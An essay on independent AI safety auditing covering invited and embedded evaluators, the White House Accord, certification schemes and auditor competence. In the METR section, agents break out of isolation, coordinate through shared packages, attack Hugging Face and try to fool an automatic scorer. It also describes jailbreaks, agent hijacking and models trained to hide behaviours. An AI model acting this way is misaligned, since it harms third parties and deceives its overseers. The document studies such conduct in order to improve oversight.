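Suppose the developer in the biological-weapons example invites three university biologists to test the model. The two sides first agree on what the team may examine, for how long, and what it may publish. After testing the model, the team shows the developer a draft so that the developer can fix problems and ask for cuts. The team then publishes its report, and people outside the project decide how to use it. An insurer may lower its premium, a hospital may put the report in its purchasing file, and a journalist may call the model "independently tested". Other biologists may object that the questions were too easy.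 If enough of these people accept the report, the model gains a communal status, in Ásta's sense.

### Evaluators who come by invitation

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, or to add to the evidence for them. Most groups doing this work are small non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which mentions METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce.

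The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public bodies, but they test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, so in this role they resemble METR more than an EU notified body. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI could run the attack itself, so accepting the result did not depend on trusting CAISI's reputation.

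Invited evaluators find it harder to show that a problem has been fixed than to find it. In April 2026, AISI found a "universal jailbreak" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method that gets around the safeguards on many kinds of request, in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the repair. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Readers therefore had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked.

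### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety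 organisation, and was under contract to METR.

#### Who granted access

OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms on 29 July. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides settled on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat.

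The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In early drafts they described the gaps in this evidence, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the last visit it gave them a much broader set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

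An evaluator without legal powers still has some leverage. It can't demand a document, but it can report that the document was missing, which gives a company a reason to provide it if the company wants readers to believe the report. This leverage has limits. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that investigators of such incidents should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. In this case, the investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

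#### Who bore the cost

METR took no payment from OpenAI, so METR and its funders presumably covered the staff's time. OpenAI provided free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The investigators valued this use at roughly $400,000, about what Brundage and colleagues expected an entire audit at AAL-1, their lowest level, to cost.

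*California is deciding who may verify AI*, a notice from the California State Senate, connects this bill with the state's plans to designate verification organisations. A designated organisation would face the same expense, and few non-profits could pay it every time a developer had an incident.

#### What the investigators could publish

METR could describe the scope and main terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed some emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

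The investigators state at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This is useful because it tells readers, who cannot see what was removed, whether the investigators thought it mattered. The investigators also disclose that, while drafting, they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this worry influenced some of their decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

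#### Why readers believed them

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described the investigators as coming from "two independent testing organizations". Many readers will have had little else to judge them by, and reporters who repeat such descriptions help confer that status.

The report itself offers better reasons to trust it. Its main findings embarrass OpenAI, so the company is unlikely to have dictated them. The investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Hugging Face, which had its own records, also reported cutting the attackers off on 13 July, the date the transcripts suggest.

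OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so comparing them could not reveal anything missing from both. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, although other agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.

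Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites the short visits and the dependence on AI analysis as reasons for doubt. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the criticisms are fair, and the investigators had already published most of them as limitations in their report. Careful readers have more reason to trust the rest of the report because of that disclosure, even though it made the report easier to attack.

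The investigation was only partly an audit. It had an agreed scope, evidence and published conclusions, but it did not measure OpenAI against a standard. A reader who fully trusts the report can learn a good deal from it about what the agents did in July, but very little about whether OpenAI has prevented a repeat.

### The September pledges and what followed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made the same promise, speaking of "employee-like access". These *embedded evaluators* would work at the developer's offices for long periods, where they could watch training, talk to staff and test finished models.

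Anthropic's Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, and one proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

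Anthropic had already named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter against combining the roles of evaluator and business partner.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may remove certain confidential details, but the evaluator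 may publicly object to the cuts. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and much wider access.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's criteria for embedded evaluators. They should have relevant expertise, including an understanding of how a model might fake good behaviour during a test, and should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it. They should also have access that extends to training and safeguards, and be free to publish. The criteria are sensible, but the company being evaluated wrote them and decides who meets them. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

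OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four organisations. The blogger thezvi sets out their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares these agreements with two of Anthropic's arrangements.

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The level of risk, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, details of model architecture |
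| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo can freely interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers only that run |
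| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

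Many safety researchers complained that this was far from what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that evaluators may ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

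The critics are right that no employee works under these conditions. In October, OpenAI also dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but colleagues who heard about it may now be more careful about what they tell Apollo. Still, four months with unreleased models and training data is a large improvement on the single week that Charnock and colleagues say evaluators had with some models in 2025. More seriously, as thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, lets METR report on the company's practices.

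### The company-chosen auditor of the White House Accord

The White House Accord turned the idea of outside review into a promise by six companies. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as they should, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
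2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The phrase "as intended" narrows the auditor's job, because the company decides what the intention is. If a developer designs a filter to stop nine out of ten dangerous questions about pathogens, and it does, an auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended. The third layer does not require anyone to ask whether nine out of ten was an acceptable target, or whether the tenth answer helps someone make a weapon.

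The Accord sets no penalty for breaking the promise and assigns no agency to supervise it. The National Law Review adds that the Accord doesn't say what the board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem. Because rules on qualifications, independence, methods and publication are also missing, two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, makes this point in Fortune (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships and independent review of their work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another working auditor, makes a similar appeal, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper and worse competitors. Both work in an industry that would gain from such rules, but the gaps in the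 Accord are real.

The government has since added dates. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which President Trump announced on 4 October. Its members met the companies on 3 December, and the companies accepted the year-end deadline for hiring auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls under audit. The White House also described the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety", which is much broader than checking controls.

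OpenAI has come closest to naming an auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as linking its four November agreements to its commitments under the Accord. Some of the work under those agreements fits the third layer well, such as Apollo's assessment of whether OpenAI would detect a model working against it. But the initial assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. As announced, none of them examines whether OpenAI's public models help people make biological weapons, although the Accord names biosecurity as one of its areas.

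Anthropic has named METR, SecureBio and Faculty, but it did so to fulfil Amodei's earlier pledge. SecureBio's work is the closest to addressing the claim about biological weapons, but it is in the tier where Anthropic can stop publication. As of early December, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not appear to have publicly named an auditor.

### AIUC-1, a private certification scheme

A private company can also create an entire certification system without government help. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), formed around AI insurance, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. It applies to AI agents, such as a program that answers customer service calls and can issue refunds. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 is about whether a particular agent is secure, safe and reliable.

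According to a press release from the accounting firm Sensiba (2026), AIUC provisionally accredited it as an assessor in the summer of 2026. Sensiba then carried out a *witness audit*, a real audit that the accreditor watches, of an agent made by Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. In November, Sensiba announced that it had full accreditation.

For each agent, the assessor reviews the code, the settings and the logs of what the agent has done for real customers. AIUC runs the technical tests, which include thousands of prompts designed to make the agent misbehave, and issues the certificate if the results are good enough.

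A witness audit tests competence better than an application form because the accreditor can watch whether the assessor asks for the right logs and notices when an answer makes no sense. The scheme also examines the product directly, which avoids the main weakness of management system certificates. Desai reports that AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants now offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, an accountants' examination of a service company's controls, with new technical tests every quarter. Quarterly tests would catch many changes that would otherwise go unnoticed during the term of a three-year certificate.

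AIUC does almost every job in the assurance process, and no higher body can suspend it. In the ISO system, separate organisations do these jobs, so each can in principle notice the others' failings. If AIUC's standard omits an important risk, its tests will probably omit it too, and the assessor it accredited has little reason to object.

Insurance might make up for some of this. An insurer that pays for the damage when a certified agent fails will lose money if its tests are too easy, so it has a reason to find out which agents are likely to fail. This incentive works only to the extent that AIUC, or an insurer that can influence it, bears the losses. It is also strongest for frequent, insurable harms such as wrongful refunds and leaked customer data. An insurer learns little from experience about a catastrophe that has never happened, and its policy will usually cap payouts, leaving someone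 else to bear the remaining losses.

AIUC-1 has status because companies that buy AI agents ask for it, or at least notice when a seller has it. The accountants' institute adds to that status by giving the scheme the backing of a name buyers already know. Buyers can ignore the certificate, and sellers can go without one unless their customers insist.

### Audits that nobody invited

Academics, journalists and people affected by AI systems sometimes audit those systems without asking the developers' permission. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed people's sex from photographs. They tested the products, which anyone could buy, on a set of photographs balanced by sex and skin tone. The highest error rate for any product was nearly 35% for darker-skinned women and no more than 1% for lighter-skinned men. When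 researchers repeated the test about a year later, all three companies had reduced their errors for darker-skinned women, although no regulator had ordered them to.

Other companies dispute the result. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

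Both can be right. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second will reoffend. A tool labels 500 people in the first group as high risk, of whom 300 reoffend, and 200 in the second, of whom 120 reoffend. The label is equally accurate for both groups, since 60% of the people who receive it reoffend. But the tool wrongly labels 40% of the people in the first group who don't reoffend (200 of 500), and only 10% of those in the second (80 of 800). An official standard could have settled which measure the maker had to satisfy. Without one, each side kept to its own measure, and courts continued to use the tool.

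Affected people can start an audit with very little equipment. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces, and posted their own comparisons. Twitter then ran a larger test, found a smaller difference that also favoured white faces, and stopped cropping most photos this way.

#### The legal risks and the proposed safe harbours

A developer can close uninvited auditors' accounts or threaten to sue them if its terms of use forbid the tests they need to run. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting the political advertisements shown to volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting its users' privacy.

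The difficulty is particularly acute for the biological-weapons claim. If someone asks a public model several hundred questions about pathogens, the developer can't tell from the questions alone whether they are a biologist testing the filter or a person it is meant to stop. Leaving every such account open would be reckless.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Under a *legal safe harbour*, developers would promise not to sue them. Under a *technical safe harbour*, developers would not close their accounts. An independent body, such as a university, could check researchers in advance or review the decision when a developer closes an account.

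A researcher needs both a promise not to sue and protection against losing her account, because her study can be cut short if the company closes the account or if her university's lawyers, worried about legal risk, make her stop. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. This policy does not prevent a company from suing, and a study of racial bias may not count as security research.

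Attackers may claim to be researchers. Checking people in advance addresses much of this problem, as does requiring them to tell the developer about a dangerous flaw before publishing it. However, a developer that hears about every flaw first can delay publication by asking for more time. A fixed deadline, such as the 90 days common in software security, limits the delay.

A safe harbour protects tests that outsiders can already run. It does not give them the access that METR had to OpenAI's transcripts, or let them examine a model that a company uses only internally. Uninvited audits are therefore best at finding harm that ordinary users encounter, and will probably miss much of what worries people about frontier developers.

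### Should recognition be enough?

The strongest practical argument for informal recognition is speed. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI on the day they agreed the terms, and they published their report six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. California's criteria for designating verification organisations are not due until May 2027. If the work had been restricted to designated bodies, nobody could have investigated the attack while the evidence and the employees' memories were fresh.

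Informal recognition also lets expertise count before officials know how to recognise it. No established profession existed for reconstructing the reasoning of 1,200 cooperating AI agents, but other researchers could read the report, question the method and decide whether to trust the team next time. This review is demanding when the readers know the subject. It works much less well for a hospital or insurer, which may see only the word "independent" in a newspaper.

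Using several evaluators also makes finding a flaw more likely. If four teams use different methods and each has an even chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. An authority that approved a single method could lose this advantage. But this figure holds only if the teams fail for unrelated reasons. If the developer withholds the one log that would reveal the flaw, all four may miss it, and four favourable reports will look more convincing than one but won't be much better evidence.

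This is why control over access is the most serious weakness. A developer can shorten the next visit, narrow the questions or invite someone else without giving a reason. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided because evaluators have no common rules to rely on. A public promise helps a little. Altman's words about "employee-like access" gave critics something definite to judge the November agreements against, and OpenAI had to answer those critics, though it did not have to change the agreements.

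The other weakness is that nobody has to act on an invited evaluator's findings. A notified body, by contrast, must act against a certificate if the provider leaves a breach uncorrected. When an invited evaluator finds a problem, the developer may fix it, dispute it or release the model anyway, and the insurer and the hospital may never hear about it. A developer can also invite several evaluators and advertise the most favourable report. Careful developers are harmed too, since they may pay for a thorough evaluation and find that a buyer does not recognise the evaluator, or receive a careless report and have no one to appeal to.

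These weaknesses matter less when the evaluator reports a problem. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked regardless of whether anyone had approved CAISI, and a developer that denied it would have had to explain why. A favourable report depends far more on what the evaluator was allowed to see, which readers usually cannot check. A report from an informally recognised evaluator is therefore a reasonable basis for believing that a model has a flaw, but a much weaker basis for believing that it is safe in some respect, such as that it will not help anyone grow a pathogen.

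A law could address the problem of access without letting officials choose every evaluator. It could require developers to admit an outside team after a serious incident, keep the relevant records and respond publicly to the findings. Under such a law, OpenAI could still have invited METR within days, but it could not have ended the investigation after the first two days. The law would also need criteria for who may be on the team, or a developer could comply by inviting people who do not know what to look for.

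## What makes an auditor competent

An AI safety audit requires skill in testing models, examining an organisation's controls, and judging whether the evidence supports the claim. A person can be very good at one of these and poor at another.

Testing the biological-weapons claim means finding out how much help the model can give. The tester has to know which laboratory steps beginners fail at, write questions that elicit the model's relevant knowledge, and tell whether the model lacks an ability or has it but isn't using it.

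An auditor examining controls has to find out what the company actually does, which requires noticing gaps in the evidence, such as a missing week of logs.

Judging evidence means deciding whether it supports the claim as worded. Suppose the claim is that an untrained person gets no more help from the model than from a search engine. The evidence shows that the model answered 30% of the pathogen questions correctly and that the company followed every procedure in its safety framework. Neither finding establishes the claim, because nobody measured how well people do with a search engine.

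An auditor can do their own specialist work well and still sign a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. A virologist, for example, might write excellent test questions but take the developer's word that she is testing the released version of the model. An accountant would check the version but might not realise that the questions are too easy.

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. The interviewees broadly agreed that professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs and how to apply it. These requirements describe what an auditor should know, which is easier to teach and test than the ability to find faults.

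### How much a clean report is worth

The value of a clean report depends on the auditor's skill. Suppose that 200 out of every 1,000 AI systems have a serious fault, and that a good auditor catches 80% of the faulty systems and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. She gives clean reports to 720 sound systems and 40 faulty ones. A clean report from her therefore lowers the estimated chance of a fault from 20% to 40/760, or about 5%.

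A weaker auditor has the same false alarm rate but catches only 30% of the faults. His clean reports cover 720 sound systems and 140 faulty ones, so a clean report lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to 140/860, or about 16%. The reader learns very little from it, even if its wording is identical to the stronger auditor's. An auditor who criticised one system in ten at random would leave the chance at 20%.

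The good auditor's fault reports are also more reliable, with two-thirds of them correct (160 of 240), compared with 43% of the weaker auditor's (60 of 140). But a developer can check whether a reported fault is real, as OpenAI could when CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent. After a clean report, nobody has a reason to look again, so an incompetent auditor probably does more harm by missing faults than by reporting false ones.

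Buyers rarely know an auditor's detection rate, so they have to infer it from a certificate, membership in a profession, past work or a practical test.

### Four kinds of proof

#### Personal certificates

ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). The exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Candidates originally needed an active credential as an information systems auditor, internal auditor or American public accountant. ISACA later extended the list, for example to members of ACCA, an accountancy body (*Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*). Candidates also need experience in IT auditing or advice, but according to an ISACA brochure they need only "some technical experience with AI systems".

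The Advanced in AI Audit exam has 90 questions and lasts two and a half hours, according to *The Advanced in AI Audit Certification Explained*, a guide from Training Camp, which sells exam courses. Holders renew the certificate every three years through continuing education and do not have to retake the exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*.

In November 2026, EC-Council (2026), a company that certifies cybersecurity professionals, launched a Certified AI Governance Auditor certificate. In the 40-hour course, candidates audit a fictional company by examining evidence, testing its controls, identifying gaps and writing up their findings. They then take a four-hour, open-book exam with 120 scenario-based questions. Candidates qualify through the official training and two years of relevant experience, or through an existing credential or equivalent experience in a field such as auditing,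 privacy or information security.

Both certificates are some evidence that the holder can examine controls. EC-Council's exercise with a fictional company is particularly sensible, because an auditor has to learn that a written policy doesn't prove anyone follows it. Neither exam can show much about whether someone can test a frontier model. Candidates have less than two minutes per question in ISACA's exam and two minutes in EC-Council's, while the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

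A buyer also needs a reason to trust whoever issued the certificate. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that the quality of the AI assurance certificates then available was hard to establish, and that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) warned that competition between issuers could make this worse. Candidates may prefer a quick, cheap course to a demanding one, which gives issuers a reason to lower their standards, just as poor auditors can undercut good ones.

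Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum training and credentials. That would limit the decline, although an official minimum for the wrong skill would not help much. A biologist could fail ISACA's entry requirements and still be the person most likely to notice that a model has given dangerous advice. Groves and colleagues suggest a more flexible scheme with separate tracks for different specialisms, so that a certificate would show what its holder can do. Their interviewees supported certification in principle but disagreed about who should provide it, and some doubted that it would make audits more effective.

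#### Membership of an established profession

Besides passing exams, licensed accountants gain experience under supervision, follow a professional code and can lose their licence for serious misconduct. They know how to select records for checking, document their work and question a manager's convenient explanation. Much of this applies directly to auditing an AI developer's controls.

In its entry requirements, ISACA assumes that an experienced auditor can learn enough about AI. This seems reasonable for checking whether a company followed its own release procedure. It is much less plausible for testing whether a model can guide a beginner through growing a pathogen. For that, the auditor may need years of laboratory work and a detailed understanding of language models. California's AB 1405 nevertheless presumes that licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules are competent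 to do covered AI audits. ISO/IEC 42006, by contrast, sets out what auditors working for certifiers of AI management systems must know about AI.

Machine learning experts can also learn to audit, but they need habits that research may not teach, such as checking whether a helpful engineer left anything out. An audit firm may do better to put an accountant and a machine learning researcher on the same team than to look for one person with both backgrounds.

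#### Track record

An evaluator's past work is good evidence of what it can find. For example, CAISI could hardly have hijacked ChatGPT Agent without skill. Past work is much weaker evidence of what the evaluator misses, because missed faults often stay hidden.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that each fault an auditor misses has a one-in-four chance of becoming public. After ten clean reports, the good auditor has an 88% chance of having avoided public embarrassment, and the weaker auditor has a 66% chance. Ten clean reports without a scandal are therefore only weak evidence that an auditor is good.

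An auditor's record also depends on how many faults there were to find and on what the developer let the auditor see. An auditor with a week of black-box access may find less than a worse auditor with three months and the model's weights. Anyone comparing their records would need to allow for these differences, which is difficult when contracts keep the details secret.

New auditors have no track record, and developers may hesitate to give them access until they have one. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that auditors develop their methods on open models, which anyone can download, and then transfer them to closed ones. Other researchers could repeat a newcomer's tests on the same model and look for faults the newcomer missed. This would produce a more informative record than a list of clients.

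#### Performance on systems with known faults

The most direct way to measure an auditor's detection rate is to plant faults in some systems and see how many the auditor finds. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had teams audit a language model trained to have a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Conmy, 2026) describes 56 language models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and others obvious. The researchers used various methods both to plant the behaviours and to train the models not to confess to them.

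The auditor in the AuditBench experiments was an AI agent that chose its own tests from a set of tools. The researchers changed the set and measured how often the agent succeeded. Some tools that had performed well when tested alone did not help the agent find more faults, which the paper calls a "tool-to-agent gap". The agent may have ignored or misunderstood useful clues that the tools produced. Whatever the cause, advertising sophisticated software does not show that a firm's auditors can use it.

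The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model being examined. Tools for inspecting a model's internals sometimes helped, but the AI agent conducting the audits did best with black-box tools. This finding qualifies the case Casper and colleagues make against black-box audits. More access makes more tests possible, but the auditor has to know how to use it. The result doesn't show that auditors can do without white-box access, because it concerns one AI agent and the tools available in early 2026, and a human team might use the same tools much better.

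Conmy also reports that the agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. It found behaviours planted by training on synthetic documents more easily than those planted by training on demonstrations, and better training against confession made them even harder to find.

An auditor's score depends on which faults the examiner chooses. If an auditor finds 90% of easy faults and 40% of hard ones, she would score 80% on a test in which four-fifths of the faults were easy, and 50% if four-fifths were hard. Either score would match her detection rate on real models only if they had a similar mix of faults. An examiner can still compare two auditors fairly by giving them the same systems, time and access.

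Short tests are weak evidence of an auditor's skill, even when the faults are realistic. Suppose an auditor catches eight planted faults out of ten. A standard 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. In the earlier example, the chance of a serious fault after a clean report would be about 13% if her true rate were at the bottom of that range and less than 1% if it were at the top. If she caught 80 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. Distinguishing an auditor who catches 80% of faults from one who catches 60% would usually take about 80 test systems per auditor.

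The test must also include systems without faults. If every system has a planted fault, an auditor who flags all of them will catch every one. Measuring the false alarm rate also takes many trials, because an auditor who raises no false alarms on ten systems without faults could still have a false alarm rate of around 25%.

Such an exam would be expensive to run, and the examiner would have to keep making new models that candidates had not seen. The AuditBench models are public, which helps researchers compare methods but also lets an auditor practise on them until she recognises the planted behaviours.

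Planted faults could also test the other two skills. An examiner could give candidates the records of an invented company in which one approval email has the wrong date and the staff tested an older version of the model. EC-Council's fictional company could serve this purpose. The examiner could test judgement by supplying accurate test results that don't support the company's claim and seeing whether the candidate signs anyway. California's agency could include such exercises when it sets criteria for independent verification organisations.

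### The British plan for an assurance profession

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying audit processes, and accrediting firms. It left certifying AI products out of the comparison.

Certifying a process could confirm, for instance, that a firm measures bias in a consistent and repeatable way. Customers would then have a better idea of what they were buying. The government was concerned that small firms could not afford certification and that many audits combine processes in ways that suit only one client. Certifying cybersecurity products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, had taken six months to a year on average. A certificate might also lead people to believe that experts agree on a method when they do not. This is a particular concern for the biological-weapons claim,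 since an auditor could follow a certified process perfectly while asking questions that are too easy.

Accreditation would make it easier for buyers to identify competent audit firms, but an accreditor needs standards to assess firms against, and few existed. UKAS had begun with bodies that certify companies' management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, which does not involve testing a model. UKAS (2025) reported that 12 more organisations were applying in a second group.

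The government preferred professional certification or registration for the near term, but thought it was too early to set up a regulator. It wanted to start with a voluntary code of ethics, a framework describing the skills assurance work requires, and a study of what information clients should give their auditors.

Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, showed that a framework was needed. People who audit governance need more leadership and strategic skill, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Both must understand risks, regulation and the sector in which a system operates. Existing occupational standards listed the necessary skills but did not specify which combination an AI auditor needs. Firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

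The government launched a consortium to do this work in June 2026, nine months after it published the plan, for an initial period of one year. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The other founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The trade association techUK, which runs the consortium's industry advisory group, says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that professional certification will probably start with AI auditing.

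Progress has been slow. *One year on* (2026), techUK's notice for a September meeting, reports that the code and the skills framework are still unfinished and that the sector has no agreed competency framework or professional body. Meanwhile, the National Physical Laboratory has set up a Centre for AI Measurement to improve the methods that assurance depends on.

The government was right to define the skills before creating a certificate, because otherwise the first popular exam might have become the definition by default. But frontier audits need teams, and certifying individuals doesn't ensure that a team has the right mix of skills. A firm could send a certified auditor to examine a model's knowledge of pathogens without a biologist. Separate certificates for testing and for examining controls would make that gap visible, but only if the audit report named the people who did each part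 of the work. A firm's accreditation could cover the composition of its teams, so certifying individuals and accrediting firms may work best together.

The framework could also turn out stronger on governance than on testing, since none of the founding organisations specialises in testing frontier models. This may not matter for a hospital's appointment software, but for the biological-weapons claim the consortium would need advice from people who have tried to get dangerous answers out of models.

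### Which organisations can assemble the skills

Stein and colleagues looked for guidance in nine existing audit regimes, nearly all American. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power networks and government contractors.

One comparison of auditing regimes ranked them using rough measures, such as specialists' salaries to estimate how rare a skill was and the number of Google News results to estimate public concern. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, claims were expensive to check and the evidence was sensitive. They were also more involved in industries dominated by a few companies. In aviation, public bodies help to develop the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices,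 private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies assess only the auditors.

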